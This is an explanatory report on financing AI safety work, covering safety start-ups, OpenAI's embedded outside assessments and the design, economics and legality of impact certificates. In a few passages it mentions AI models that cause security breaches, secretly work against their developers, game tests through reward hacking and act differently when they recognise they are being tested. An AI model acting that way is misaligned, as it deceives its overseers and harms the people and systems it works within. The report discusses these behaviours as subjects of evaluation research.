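The payoff can also arrive within the life of a venture fund. Irregular had revenue when it announced its $80 million, and Dante was gaining its first paying customers before it was a year old. Investors can also profit if a larger company buys the start-up. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 on talks with Goodfire, which investors had valued at $1.25 billion in February. A sale at $5 billion would have roughly quadrupled the value of a share bought in February.

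Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A sale could have rewarded investors while making Goodfire's tools less widely available, because OpenAI would have had a reason to keep the best ones from its rivals.

### Safety research inside AI companies

AI developers also do safety research themselves, but how much they spend is hard to say because the same work often improves the product. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, from the research organisation Apart, compared $67 billion a year of investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety. A reader objected that the larger sum already included a good deal of work on reliability, security, monitoring and even alignment, and Apart accepted the point.

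A developer has commercial reasons to pay for this work. Customers want models that follow instructions, and a serious failure can damage the developer itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire as staff tried to understand the cause. Public commitments also give developers a reason to pay. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its new programme of outside assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord.

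OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations in that programme. Their work gives an idea of which safety questions matter to a developer in late 2026:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR, which evaluates advanced models, plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results.
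- Transluce, which builds tools for analysing AI behaviour, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the review will last six weeks.
- Goodfire is using its interpretability tools to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

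All of this concerns OpenAI's own models, training and safeguards. A developer has less reason to pay for research on how its models interact with other companies' models, or on how society should cope when safeguards fail.

An older survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), found similar gaps. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers, and little prospect of stronger incentives for companies, in three areas: models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them, safety among many interacting AI systems, and systems that are safe by design. The survey excludes research that the companies kept private. It also predates the boom in AI agents, which has probably given companies more reason to study interacting systems.

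Short time horizons also limit the safety work that companies fund. Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work with early benefits. That is sensible for a company whose models change quickly, but it leaves slower research to others.

### The case for safety start-ups

Ralston compares AI safety with aviation and cybersecurity. Decades of safety work made people comfortable flying, and cybersecurity is a $300 billion industry that lets other businesses operate online. He expects AI safety companies to make money in a similar way, by giving customers enough confidence to use AI.

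Mawby and Landes, who encourage people to found such companies, argue in the BlueDot essay that a product spreads more easily than a research paper, because a manager who has never thought about misaligned AI can still buy a monitoring tool. They also argue that once companies can buy a safeguard, a government can require them to have it. A start-up could therefore contribute to a public good by making a future rule practical, even if it couldn't collect the full benefit of that rule.

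They also argue that safety work belongs at several points in the supply chain. A card payment passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank, and each can try to stop fraud. Similarly, an AI agent's action may pass through several services before it has any effect. A company running one of those services can block a harmful action and also learn which threats occur in practice.

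A company soon learns from its sales whether customers want its product, whereas a research group can continue for years as long as it persuades grantmakers. Start-ups can also offer employees shares and raise money from many investors, while safety charities depend on a small number of donors.

The essay uses Stripe to argue that if a founder doesn't build a product, others may not build it for years. People had been paying online since the 1990s, but Stripe didn't launch its simple way for developers to accept online payments until 2010. Even if someone would eventually build a safety product, a founder who releases it six months earlier may prevent some harm.

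Some of the essay's other examples are weaker support for the case for start-ups. Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt, and WhatsApp added strong encryption to a service that billions of people now use. Mawby and Landes acknowledge that these cases required a large company's resources and market position. A young company that gave away its only valuable invention might not survive, and its investors would have little reason to approve the decision.

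### Drift, added capability and false assurance

A common objection is that safety companies drift towards whatever sells. Mawby and Landes accept that many start-ups with a strong safety purpose will move into capabilities work or neighbouring markets. They reply that researchers also face distorted incentives, such as pressure to please grantmakers and publish at prestigious conferences, and that changing direction is good if the original idea was poor.

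This reply works best for problems that customers can see. If no business buys a tool for stopping data leaks, the tool may well be bad. A lack of sales is little evidence against research on preventing a catastrophe in ten years' time, because the people who would benefit were never going to be customers. The essay itself says that plenty of important work has no business willing to pay for it.

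Founders can try to protect their company's purpose through its legal structure. Apart advised founders to take investment late, keep control, and avoid rapid growth until the company has a proven product and incentives that match its safety aims. Anthropic and OpenAI went further by giving outsiders without a financial stake a large say in running the company. OpenAI also capped returns for investors and employees.

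Weiss doubts that such structures do much. Directors with formal control may still give way to investors or partners whose money and computing power the company needs to survive. Outside directors may know too little about the technology to spot a danger. A profit cap has little effect on an investor who mainly wants access to the technology, and it can make other investors less willing to give up value now for safety later. An unusual structure may also drive away money and talent. Weiss adds that directors of ordinary companies can already consider safety if they plausibly connect it to long-term value. On this view, becoming a public benefit corporation, as Apollo Research did, offers limited protection by itself.

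A second objection is that safety products can make AI more capable or speed up its use. Goodfire's methods for reducing hallucinations also make a model more useful, and the company wants to change how developers train models. Ralston presents faster adoption as an advantage and warns that AI's acceleration will stall unless someone deals with the risks. But faster adoption gives people who think AI is already advancing too fast a reason for concern. In Gan's model, laboratories respond to safer technology by going faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

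Supporters of safety start-ups reply that far more people and money already go into capabilities, so a small company adds little to the overall pace. They add that people who wanted to slow AI down would still need tools to monitor and test it. The first reply is convincing for a small monitoring company, but less so for a company that changes how the largest models learn, which is also the kind of success that would make investors the most money.

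People on both sides of the debate over whether safety start-ups do more good than harm usually cite Anthropic. Its founders started it as a safety company, and it now builds some of the world's most capable models. It has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. One company with such mixed effects cannot show which side is right about safety start-ups in general.

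The third danger is that a product looks safe but isn't. A proof shows that a program obeys the stated rule, but the rule may omit something important. A certificate may cover only the failures that the certifier thought to test for. Customers who could easily detect these gaps would have less need to buy the product.

Outside testing of advanced models has a similar weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its public release. By then, the developer may have been using it internally for months. Risk also depends on how the developer monitors its models, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

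The OpenAI programme gives evaluators more access, but with restrictions. Apollo Research has six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators.

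EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions may prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definite conclusion. The agreement partly remedies this by letting the evaluators tell the public about the conditions and limits of their work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. Readers can then see what the evaluators couldn't check, although those questions remain unanswered.

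An insurer that certifies AI agents, such as AIUC, may have to pay for the damage if it certifies a dangerous one. This gives it a financial reason to test carefully, which an ordinary auditor may lack. Insurance works best for failures that are frequent enough to price and small enough for the insurer to cover.

Mawby and Landes also argue that although a company may keep its discoveries secret, the research would not exist at all without the company. This assumes that start-ups bring new people into the field instead of taking them from charities and universities. Goodfire says that its team includes people who left non-profits they had founded or put academic careers on hold, so the assumption is at best partly true. Goodfire does publish some of its research, which reduces the loss from secrecy.

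### Work without a commercial buyer

Ralston himself thinks that profit is unlikely to solve some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human survival and permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance. He calls for public investment and international cooperation as well as research. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* draws a similar boundary around its business, which it says is "not about governance or theory". Several kinds of work therefore still lack a commercial buyer, or have one who would pay for only a small part of their value:

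- **Basic research on aligning systems far more capable than today's.** There is no product to sell yet, and the results may come too late for a venture fund. If the research succeeds, every developer can copy the idea.
- **Independent investigation of a developer's internal use of AI.** Only the developer can provide access, and it may not want to pay for findings that could delay a release or embarrass it. Most of the people at risk are outside the company.
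- **Public tests of dangerous abilities.** Nobody has to pay to use a published test, so a private testing company earns more by keeping its best tests to itself.
- **Research on how different companies' AI systems interact.** A business will pay to monitor its own agents, but no single business bears the cost when agents from many companies together disrupt a market or a network.
- **Ways to check international agreements on AI.** The benefit goes to whole populations, and governments may not buy the tools until they have signed an agreement. Lucid Computing's location checks might help, but its customers pay to know where their own AI runs.
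- **Protection against surveillance and political repression.** The people who need it may have little money, while the governments and companies with the largest budgets may be the ones doing the surveillance.
- **Attempts to show that a popular safety method fails.** The company that sells the method has little reason to fund them. Its customers would all benefit from the answer, but each would rather let another customer pay.

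## How an impact market works, step by step

Suppose a team wants to run a safety study that costs $100,000, has a 10% chance of success and would produce nothing to sell. In an impact market, the team's founder issues an impact certificate, a record that entitles its holders to a share of any later payment for the study's good results. The founder keeps 20% of the certificate and sells 80% to a seed investor for $100,000, which values the whole certificate at $125,000.

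The founder spends the $100,000 on the study. Two years later a retroactive funder, such as a foundation, looks at the result and pays $2 million for the certificate if the study succeeded, or nothing if it failed.

| | At the start | Two years later, if the study succeeded | Overall, if it succeeded | Overall, if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founder** | Receives $100,000 and spends it on the study | Receives $400,000 | +$400,000 | $0 |
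| **Seed investor** | Pays $100,000 | Receives $1.6 million | +$1.5 million | −$100,000 |
| **Retroactive funder** | Pays nothing | Pays $2 million | −$2 million | $0 |

In both cases the three results add up to a loss of $100,000, the cost of the study. If the study fails, the seed investor bears that loss. The investor gets back $160,000 on average but nothing nine times out of ten, so the deal is attractive only if the average makes up for the risk and the wait.

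Some organisations can start work without a seed investor by using staff and money from their other projects. Protocol Labs, a company that develops open-source network technology, describes how the Berlin non-profit ProjectTogether did this in 2022 to help refugees from Ukraine. Funders paid for the work afterwards. A new research team usually has no other projects to draw on.

### How the idea developed

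Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed certificates of impact in 2014. Anyone who did something good could issue a certificate for it and sell it. Buyers would treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed, and would pay as much for it as they would have paid to make the deed happen. According to EA Forum's *Certificate of impact*, the credit passes to the buyer, and the organisation that did the work must acknowledge that it has sold its impact. An investor could finance a project in return for its certificate, then resell the certificate to a philanthropist. Christiano left open how to set up such a market.

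In July 2021 Jinglan Wang and co-authors, working with Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, proposed a dedicated buyer called the "Results Oracle", an organisation that would reward projects after they had proved valuable. The reasoning, as Matuschak explains in *Retroactive public goods funding*, is that people are often much surer of a project's value in hindsight. The oracle could pay a team directly or offer to buy a digital token tied to the project at a guaranteed minimum price. Investors could hold the token in the hope of a reward.

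Optimism, which runs a network built on Ethereum, adopted the idea of paying for work after it is done. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* reports that 69 selected members voted on how to divide 10 million of the network's own tokens among projects that had supported its software. Owocki's *Retroactive Funding* (2026) finds that the practice has since spread to other blockchain networks, including Filecoin and Celo, but lists the timing of payments as one of its unsolved problems. Seed investors are meant to solve this problem.

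Dawn Drescher's *Toward Impact Markets* (2022) gives these investors a central role. Its design resembles a prize contest in which entrants can sell shares of any prize they might win. To discourage reckless projects, Drescher asks funders to reward only work that looked beneficial both before it began and afterwards.

A few months later, Scott Alexander worked through the practical choices in *Impact Markets*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He called the eventual buyers "final oracular funders" because their judgement settles what a certificate is worth. He leaned towards a market with many small shares, a few very large funders, and investors who were well off but not professionals.

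Hypercerts, which David Dalrymple introduced in June 2022, are a standard format for certificates, not a complete market. Each one records who did what work and when, and what effects the work had over what period. It can also list the owner's rights. Protocol Labs leaves the people involved to decide whether to sell a hypercert before or after the work, auction it, or give it to a donor as a thank-you.

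### What a certificate gives its holder

The investor owns 80% of the certificate, not of the study's findings, which are still a public good if the team publishes them. The certificate is worth money only because somebody has chosen to pay its holders. If a funder decides not to buy, investors have no claim against it unless it has made a binding promise.

Certificates don't usually give investors control over the project either. Company shares often come with votes, but Alexander opposes adding voting rights to certificates because they would be very hard to enforce. Investors could sue a founder who stole their money, but they would have to accept losses caused by incompetence, as grantmakers do now.

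The transfer of credit in Christiano's design is harder to put into practice. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that a scientist who cures malaria shows the world she is a brilliant biologist, and she cannot sell that reputation to a foundation. People may also resent a billionaire who claims to have built a village's water pump because he bought the certificate. One solution is to sell only the credit for funding the project. Another is a convention that the team can sell half the certificate but must keep the other half as recognition for its work.

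The eventual buyer may value credit for a project even if a profit-seeking investor does not. In May 2021 the charity Noora Health, which runs educational programmes for mothers of newborns in South Asia, auctioned a digital token representing its work. The technology investor Paul Graham paid about $5.2 million, more than twice the opening price. But according to the EA Forum, Graham was a long-time supporter and the money was for future work, so the sale is weak evidence that strangers would buy the credit for a finished project.

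Holders also need to know that nobody has sold the same achievement twice. If a founder issues one certificate for "the study" and another for "the paper reporting the study", two investors could both expect payment for the same result. A standard record such as a hypercert makes overlapping claims easier to spot. It also lets holders split a certificate by type of benefit. In Protocol Labs' example, a project cuts carbon emissions and improves local health, and one funder buys the carbon part while another buys the health part.

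### How investors share a project

If several people finance the study together, each needs to know that the others will pay. An investor who puts in $40,000 gets nothing if the team never raises the other $60,000. Alexander prefers to solve this with an assurance contract, which the crowdfunding site Kickstarter also uses. Investors promise to buy shares, but they pay only if the promises add up to the full cost.

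Expanding a project can also cause its original investors to lose money. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, investors pay $1 million for a malaria project that produces $5 million of benefits, and other investors then add $9 million for an extension that achieves nothing. If everyone holds the same kind of share, the original investors own a tenth of the shares and receive $500,000, half of what they put in, although they judged both plans correctly. The project can avoid this by issuing a separate certificate for the extension.

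An auction can set the share price. Manifund, a charity that runs a funding website, describes its method in *Impact certificates*. Each investor offers a sum and states a value for the whole project. Manifund accepts offers from the highest valuation downwards until it has sold all the shares, and every buyer pays the share price set by the lowest accepted valuation.

For example, suppose a team needs at least $5,000. It receives offers of $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000, and $3,000 at $5,000. The first three offers total $6,000, so they buy the whole certificate at a valuation of $6,000. The team gets $1,000 more than its minimum, and the last bidder gets nothing.

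Alexander also considered an auction in which investors compete by accepting a smaller share. One investor might offer $1 million for 25% of a certificate, and another the same sum for 21%. The founder would keep the rest as recognition but could not sell it, so competition among investors would reduce what the retroactive funder eventually pays.

### Who decides what a success is worth

In the running example, everybody knows a success will bring $2 million. Real funders have to decide what counts as success and how much to pay for it, and investors have to guess both years earlier.

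A funder could publish a price list, such as $1,000 for every life saved. Investors can easily predict these payments, but a price list works only for benefits that can be counted, and nobody can count the disasters that a safety method has prevented. It also encourages people to raise the measured number as cheaply as possible, whether or not they achieve what the funder wanted.

Astral Codex Ten offers a looser rule for AI alignment. The funder might pay $500,000 for an insight as important as specific earlier ones it has named, and $100,000 for a minor but useful one. Alternatively, the funder could ask what it would have paid at the start for a project that was certain to turn out this well. This resembles ordinary grantmaking, but the answer may depend on which employee decides, and that employee may be under pressure to keep costs down. Funders could become more predictable by publishing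 what they would have paid for a list of past projects.

Another method is to divide a fixed sum. In 2023 Alexander and the prediction-market company Manifold ran a small round for forecasting projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* set out the rules. The funder would spend three times what investors had put in, up to $20,000, and divide it in proportion to the judges' valuations. If the funder was spending the full $20,000 and the judges valued three projects at $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000, the holders of their certificates would get $14,000, $4,000 and $2,000.

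If the funder sets aside a fixed sum, each investor's payment depends on how much everyone else invests. If investors put $10 million into projects competing for $1 million, they lose 90% of their money on average, however good the projects are. A funder with no fixed limit avoids this problem, but investors then depend on the funder staying interested. A new director might buy fewer certificates or move the money to another cause.

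Having several funders reduces this danger. Alexander's 2024 round had five possible buyers, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But he warned in Astral Codex Ten that most of them worked in specific areas, so a project might have only one or two realistic buyers. He also said he would not buy certificates he valued at less than half their starting price. Under that rule, a modest result from the safety study, worth $60,000, would earn its investor nothing, because half the starting price is $62,500.

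When the funder pays also affects what they can judge. Impact Markets' *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, also by Drescher, gives the example of a scientific paper. After two or three years it is fairly clear whether the authors finished it and anybody read it, but most of its impact becomes clear only after about ten. A funder who pays for the safety study after two years would therefore be judging its early reception more than its effect on the safety of AI systems.

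Funders could leave part of this work to specialists. Protocol Labs expects independent evaluators to build reputations, as credit-rating agencies do. An evaluator who praised every project would be useless to a funder with a limited budget, so in principle evaluators have a reason to be frank. Somebody would still have to pay them, and investors with millions of dollars at stake would have a reason to influence them.

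Finally, the funder has to buy the shares. If it negotiates with each holder separately, it can make them undercut each other, especially when there is no other buyer. To prevent this, Buterin proposes that the funder announce a value for the whole project and buy any share at that rate. A funder that valued the study at $2 million would pay $20,000 for each 1% of the certificate, whoever held it.

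### Selling a certificate early

Most designs let investors sell their shares before a retroactive funder decides. Suppose early results after one year raise the study's chance of success from 10% to 40%. The investor's 80% share now has an expected payment of $640,000. A second investor might buy it for $500,000, giving the first investor five times the original outlay. The second investor would take over the remaining risk, hoping to receive $1.6 million a year later.

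Early sales could help a venture fund that has to return money to its investors by a set date. The price also shows what people with money at stake think of the project. In the Results Oracle proposal, trading in a project's token works as a prediction market, because the price reflects how much traders expect the oracle to pay.

These benefits require enough buyers. If only a few people trade a certificate, one investor who needs cash quickly can push down its price by selling, and others may take the drop as bad news about the research. An early sale also brings no new money to the project unless the founder is the seller.

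### Chains of retroactive funders

A retroactive funder can also resell a certificate it has bought. The foundation that paid $2 million for the safety study's certificate might sell it eight years later, when laboratories have adopted the method and its value is clearer. Impact Markets argues that a chain of such buyers would remove any sharp distinction between investors and early retroactive funders, who would differ mainly in how much risk they accept and how much they care about profit.

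Drescher gives the example of companies that grow meat from animal cells. They need research they can't yet afford, so they could promise to spend part of the money from a future stock-market listing on certificates for useful research. The companies would buy these certificates from funders who had already paid the researchers. A company would owe money only if it succeeded, and by then it would have plenty.

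The later buyer has to pay enough to cover projects that fail after the first sale. Drescher suggests that if one in five projects fails between the two sales, the later buyer might pay 120% of the earlier price for the rest. At that price, a foundation that bought five certificates for $2 million each would spend $10 million but get back only $9.6 million for the four successful ones. It would need 125% of the earlier price, or $2.5 million each, to break even, and more to make up for the years of waiting.

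A chain of resales lets each buyer take on a smaller and more predictable part of the risk. But it still needs a final buyer who wants the impact itself and does not expect to resell it. If investors doubt that such a buyer will appear, they will pay less at every earlier sale.

### When a certificate is a security

Under US law, anyone who sells securities such as stocks or bonds to the public must register the offer and disclose detailed information, unless an exemption applies. Other arrangements can also count as securities under the Howey test, the standard test described in Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification*. An arrangement is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

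The certificate in the running example probably meets this test. The investor pays $100,000, shares the outcome with the founder, and expects a profit from the team's research. A lawyer Alexander consulted in 2022 also concluded that impact certificates were unregistered securities, but said people could legally sell them in the United States to accredited investors.

Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, a person can qualify as an accredited investor with a net worth of more than $1 million, not counting their main home (*Accredited Investors*, 2024). According to *Investor Bulletin Accredited Investors*, a person can also qualify if they earned more than $200,000 in each of the previous two years, or $300,000 together with a spouse, and expect to do so again. Sellers do not have to give these investors the disclosures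 that a public offer requires. Venture funds and wealthy individuals could therefore still take part, but most of the public could not.

Lawyers for the Future Fund, a charity associated with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also said that impact markets were legal if they admitted only accredited investors. Alexander reported their opinion in Astral Codex Ten in 2023, after FTX collapsed. He did not fully trust the opinion because he thought the lawyers worked for FTX.

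Turning a certificate into a blockchain token does not remove the securities-law problem. In March, the SEC (2026) published an interpretation of how securities law applies to crypto assets. The law firm Chapman and Cutler explains that under this interpretation the asset itself is not a security, and that whether securities law applies depends on the transaction, particularly on what the issuer promises. A hypercert given to a donor as a thank-you would probably raise few difficulties, but if a founder sold the same hypercert with a promise to do research and share any reward, the sale would look much more like an investment contract.

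Letting the public resell certificates adds another legal burden, because the organiser is then running something like a stock exchange, which requires further SEC approval. Alexander said in 2024 that his project and Manifund were not equipped to get it.

### What a charity may pay to investors

A US charity may pay a private business a fair price for something that serves its mission, such as mosquito nets, but it may not operate for the benefit of private interests. It's unclear how these rules apply when a charity buys a certificate from an investor. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that he knew of no legal precedent, and that officials might find it strange for a charity to pay large sums to venture capitalists.

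In the running example, regulators might object that the foundation would pay $1.6 million to somebody who had put in $100,000, for a study that already existed. The foundation could reply that investors also pay for the nine out of ten studies that fail, so they average only $160,000 for each $100,000 they invest. Its case would probably be stronger if it had announced its offer before the study began, because investors would then have supplied the money in response to the offer. Without a precedent, nobody can be sure that regulators would accept this argument.

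A government, company or individual spending their own money does not have to protect a charity's tax status. Alexander used his own money for the payments in the 2023 round, some of it from his blog's subscribers. He still thought there might be legal problems if he both provided the money and decided who received it, so he planned to use other judges.

### Cash profits or money for charity

The proposals by Christiano, Buterin, Drescher and Alexander all allow investors to keep their profits. With hypercerts, users decide whether to allow this. Organisers have run some markets in which investors can only give their winnings away, because of the legal difficulties.

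| Arrangement | Who could invest | What investors could do with the proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting round, 2023 | Accredited investors | Keep them as cash |
| Shares in AI essay prizes, 2023 | Accredited investors | Keep them as cash |
| Shares in AI essay prizes, 2023, after a change to the rules | Everyone else | Give them to charity |
| Alexander's grants round, 2024 | Anyone | Give them to charity |
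| Manifund's standard certificates | Accredited investors | Give them to charity |

The essay prizes, worth $225,000 in total, came from a contest about AI safety run by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. *Manifund x AI Worldviews* explains how authors could sell shares in their possible winnings. If an author sold 20% for $1,000 and then won $25,000, the investor would receive $5,000. Open Philanthropy ran an ordinary contest and allowed authors to share their prizes, so it did not have to buy any certificates or deal with the investors.

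Tax treatment also differs between the two kinds of market. In the 2023 forecasting round, the organisers expected the tax authorities to treat investors' gains as ordinary investment income. In the 2024 round, investors could deduct what they spent on certificates from their taxable income, because it counted as a donation to Manifund. They got no second deduction when they gave away their winnings.

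If the study in the running example succeeds in a charity-only market, the seed investor receives $1.6 million to donate. That could appeal to someone who already planned to give away $100,000 and believes they can pick good projects. An investor seeking only personal profit would lose the $100,000 whether or not the study succeeded, apart from any tax saving. Charity-only markets can therefore redirect donations towards safety research, but they give profit-seeking investors no reason to pay for it.

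## When buying a certificate pays, and who keeps the gain

An investor who can keep the winnings will apply the same test to an impact certificate as to any other investment. On average it must bring in at least *C* × (1 + *r*)ᵀ, where *C* now stands for the project's cost, *r* is the required yearly return and *T* is the number of years of waiting. The certificate brings in nothing unless the project succeeds, which has a chance of *p*, and the funder then pays for the success, which the investor thinks has a chance of *q*. If both happen, the investor receives a share *s* of the payment *V*. The certificate is worth buying if

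*p* × *q* × *s* × *V* ≥ *C* × (1 + *r*)ᵀ

In the running example, the investor pays $100,000 for 80% of the certificate of a study with a 10% chance of success, and waits two years. Suppose the investor wants 25% a year, within the 10% to 30% range that Impact Markets assumes. The $100,000 then has to become $156,250 on average. If the investor is certain that the funder will pay for a success, *V* must be at least $1.95 million, so the $2 million in the example is just enough. If the investor thinks there is only a 50% chance that the funder will pay for a success, *V* must be at least $3.9 million.

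| Study's chance of success | Payment needed if investors are certain of it | If they give it a 75% chance | If they give it a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | $1.95 million | $2.60 million | $3.91 million |
| **20%** | $0.98 million | $1.30 million | $1.95 million |
| **40%** | $0.49 million | $0.65 million | $0.98 million |

Waiting also costs the funder more. With a 10% chance of success and full trust, a funder who paid after five years would have to offer $3.8 million, and one who paid after ten years, $11.6 million. A funder who waits to see whether laboratories adopt a safety method therefore needs a much larger budget than one who pays when the paper comes out.

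### The price of a success under grants

A foundation could instead give ten such studies $100,000 each. On average one would succeed, so each success would cost $1 million, about half the $1.95 million required through the impact market. Of the extra $950,000, about $560,000 pays investors for waiting and taking the risk, and about $390,000 is the founder's 20% share.

For the market to match the $1 million price, investors would have to pick studies that succeed about 20% of the time if they fully trust the funder to pay, or 39% if they think there is a 50% chance of being paid. These rates are slightly too high because they don't account for the two extra years a foundation can keep its money invested if it pays later. If it earns 5% a year, $1 million grows to $1.10 million, and investors who fully trust the funder need a success rate of about 18%.

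Investors want their money back with a return, so their funding doesn't make the research cheaper. A market beats grants only if investors choose better projects, projects cost less to evaluate, or the prospect of payment makes teams work harder or better.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives an example of an investor who selects projects better than a funder does. The funder backs malaria projects that cost $1 million each and succeed a quarter of the time, so each success costs it $4 million. The investor picks winners half the time and spends only $2 million per success. Both gain if the funder buys a successful project's certificate at any price between those two sums. But the example doesn't include a return for the time the investor waits to be paid. If the investor wants 25% a year for two years, the lowest acceptable price rises to $3.1 million, and if founders also keep a fifth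 of each certificate, it rises to $3.9 million. The funder then saves at most about $0.1 million per success, even though the investor is twice as good at picking winners.

Impact Markets writes the comparison as a product of two ratios. The first is the funder's cost of backing the project divided by the investor's cost. The second is the investor's estimate of the chance of success divided by the funder's estimate. An investor should be interested if the product exceeds the growth available elsewhere. This is the same as the condition above when the funder pays up to its own cost per success, there is full trust, and the investor buys the whole certificate.

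The ratios help show which projects suit a market. Drescher describes a charity that has succeeded at the same project ten times and needs $1 million to repeat it. The funder puts the chance of success at 99%, so it would pay only about $10,000 extra to avoid the risk. An investor who could earn at least 10% elsewhere would want at least $100,000 extra, so the two make no deal.

For a team with no track record, the funder might estimate a 10% chance of success and the investor 20%. The funder would then pay up to $10 million for a success, while an investor who wants a 30% return for waiting a year would accept as little as $6.5 million, so any price between the two would suit both. Exploratory safety research looks more like this case, but the deal still depends on the investor having a good reason for the optimism. If the true chance is 10%, an investor who accepts $6.5 million loses 35%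 of the investment on average.

### Selection, evaluation and effort

People close to a project often know more about its chances than a distant funder does. The Market Shaping Accelerator's *Market Shaping Resources* lists as an advantage of pull funding that the better-informed innovating firms bear the technological risk. But in an impact market, the founder passes much of that risk to investors. A founder who privately expects the safety study to fail can still sell 80% of the certificate and pay the team for two years. The investors have to notice this themselves or ask the founder to put in some money too.

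The economists Sayed and Snyder find that pull funding screens firms on both their costs and their chances of success. This brings in firms that are more likely to succeed, but it also lets them collect more than they need, because their costs are lower and their chances are better. For example, a funder that offers $1.95 million for any successful study pays the full amount even if the successful team had twice the usual chance and half the usual cost. That team's investors would have accepted a quarter of that amount.

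Investors also have to predict the funder's later opinion. Drescher argues that they could do this better than the funder's own staff because they can specialise in a field such as AI safety, and can find good researchers who live far from the major funders or are poor at networking. A prediction market, in which people bet on whether a project will succeed, could supply some of the same information. The foundation could then use the odds to choose its grants and avoid paying investors 25% a year to finance the research. But people who only place bets have less reason to find new teams or to help them once the work begins.

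Certificates could save money on evaluation even if investors choose studies no better than the foundation does. Suppose the foundation spends $20,000 on choosing each grant, including time spent on proposals it rejects. Each success then costs it $1.2 million. Investors who already knew the teams and spent nothing on choosing could match that price with a hit rate of 16%. If they also spent $20,000 on each study, they would again need 20%. Total spending on evaluation could be even higher if several investors each investigated the same study.

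The funder also has to evaluate the finished work, which James Grugett doubts is easy even in hindsight. Estimating the impact of a deworming programme to within a factor of ten would take careful data collection, and perhaps repeated interviews with a random sample of the people it treated. Grugett adds that a team selling certificates could spend money publicising good results instead of achieving them. Safety research may be even harder to judge, because its main benefit is disasters that never happen.

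Founders would work harder mainly because they keep a share of the certificate. In the running example, a success pays the founder about $400,000, while an ordinary grant pays nothing extra for success. Keeping 20% of the certificate for the founder raises the price of a success by a quarter, so to break even, it must also raise the chance of success by a quarter, from 10% to 12.5%. Investors can also help directly, for example with the introductions to useful people and bulk computing credits that Drescher mentions. This help would reduce *C*, but at a 10% chance of success and a payment of $1 million, the study would have to cost investors no more than about $51,000.

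Fixed costs are also a problem for small projects. In *A fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and impact markets generally* (2023), Drescher expects most projects on her funding platform to need $10,000 to $100,000 to get started. If each certificate required $10,000 of legal and administrative work, that would add 10% to the cost of a $100,000 study but double the cost of a $10,000 one.

### Why investors may doubt the promise

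Once the safety study has succeeded, anyone can use its findings, so the foundation gains nothing more from that study by paying for it. Its main reasons to pay are to keep its word and to attract investors to later studies, and the second reason no longer applies if it plans to close the programme.

If investors think there is only a 50% chance that a foundation will pay, it has to offer $3.9 million for a success instead of $1.95 million, even if it intends to pay. If the foundation keeps its word, the extra money goes to the certificate holders, who would earn about 77% a year on average instead of the 25% they wanted.

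Owning many certificates protects investors from bad luck in the research. An investor in ten studies has a 35% chance that all of them fail, but with thirty studies the chance is about 4%. Owning more certificates doesn't protect against an unreliable funder, because if the only buyer withdraws, all thirty lose their value.

The foundation could put the money in escrow, an account that a third party holds and releases on agreed terms. Suppose it sets up an account for ten studies that start at the same time. On average one will succeed, but several could. If the account holds $3.9 million when payment is due, it can pay in full for two successes, which is enough about 93% of the time. If three or more studies succeeded, their investors would have to share the money. Sayed and Snyder find that a shared pot of this kind is the form of pull funding that costs the funder the least to finance.

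Escrow still ties up a lot of money. At 5% interest, the foundation would have to deposit about $3.5 million at the start, enough to pay for 35 studies directly. It also has to promise more than the payments are worth today, because firms discount money that arrives years later. The Center for Global Development gives the example of an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, for a vaccine against methane emissions. With a subsidy of roughly $10 on each of about 92 million doses, and firms discounting at 8% a year, the funder's promise adds up to $952 million.

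An escrow account shows that the money exists, but somebody still has to decide whether the study succeeded. If the foundation gets unspent money back, it has a reason to judge harshly. It could reduce that temptation by appointing independent judges or by agreeing in advance to give any leftover money to other safety research.

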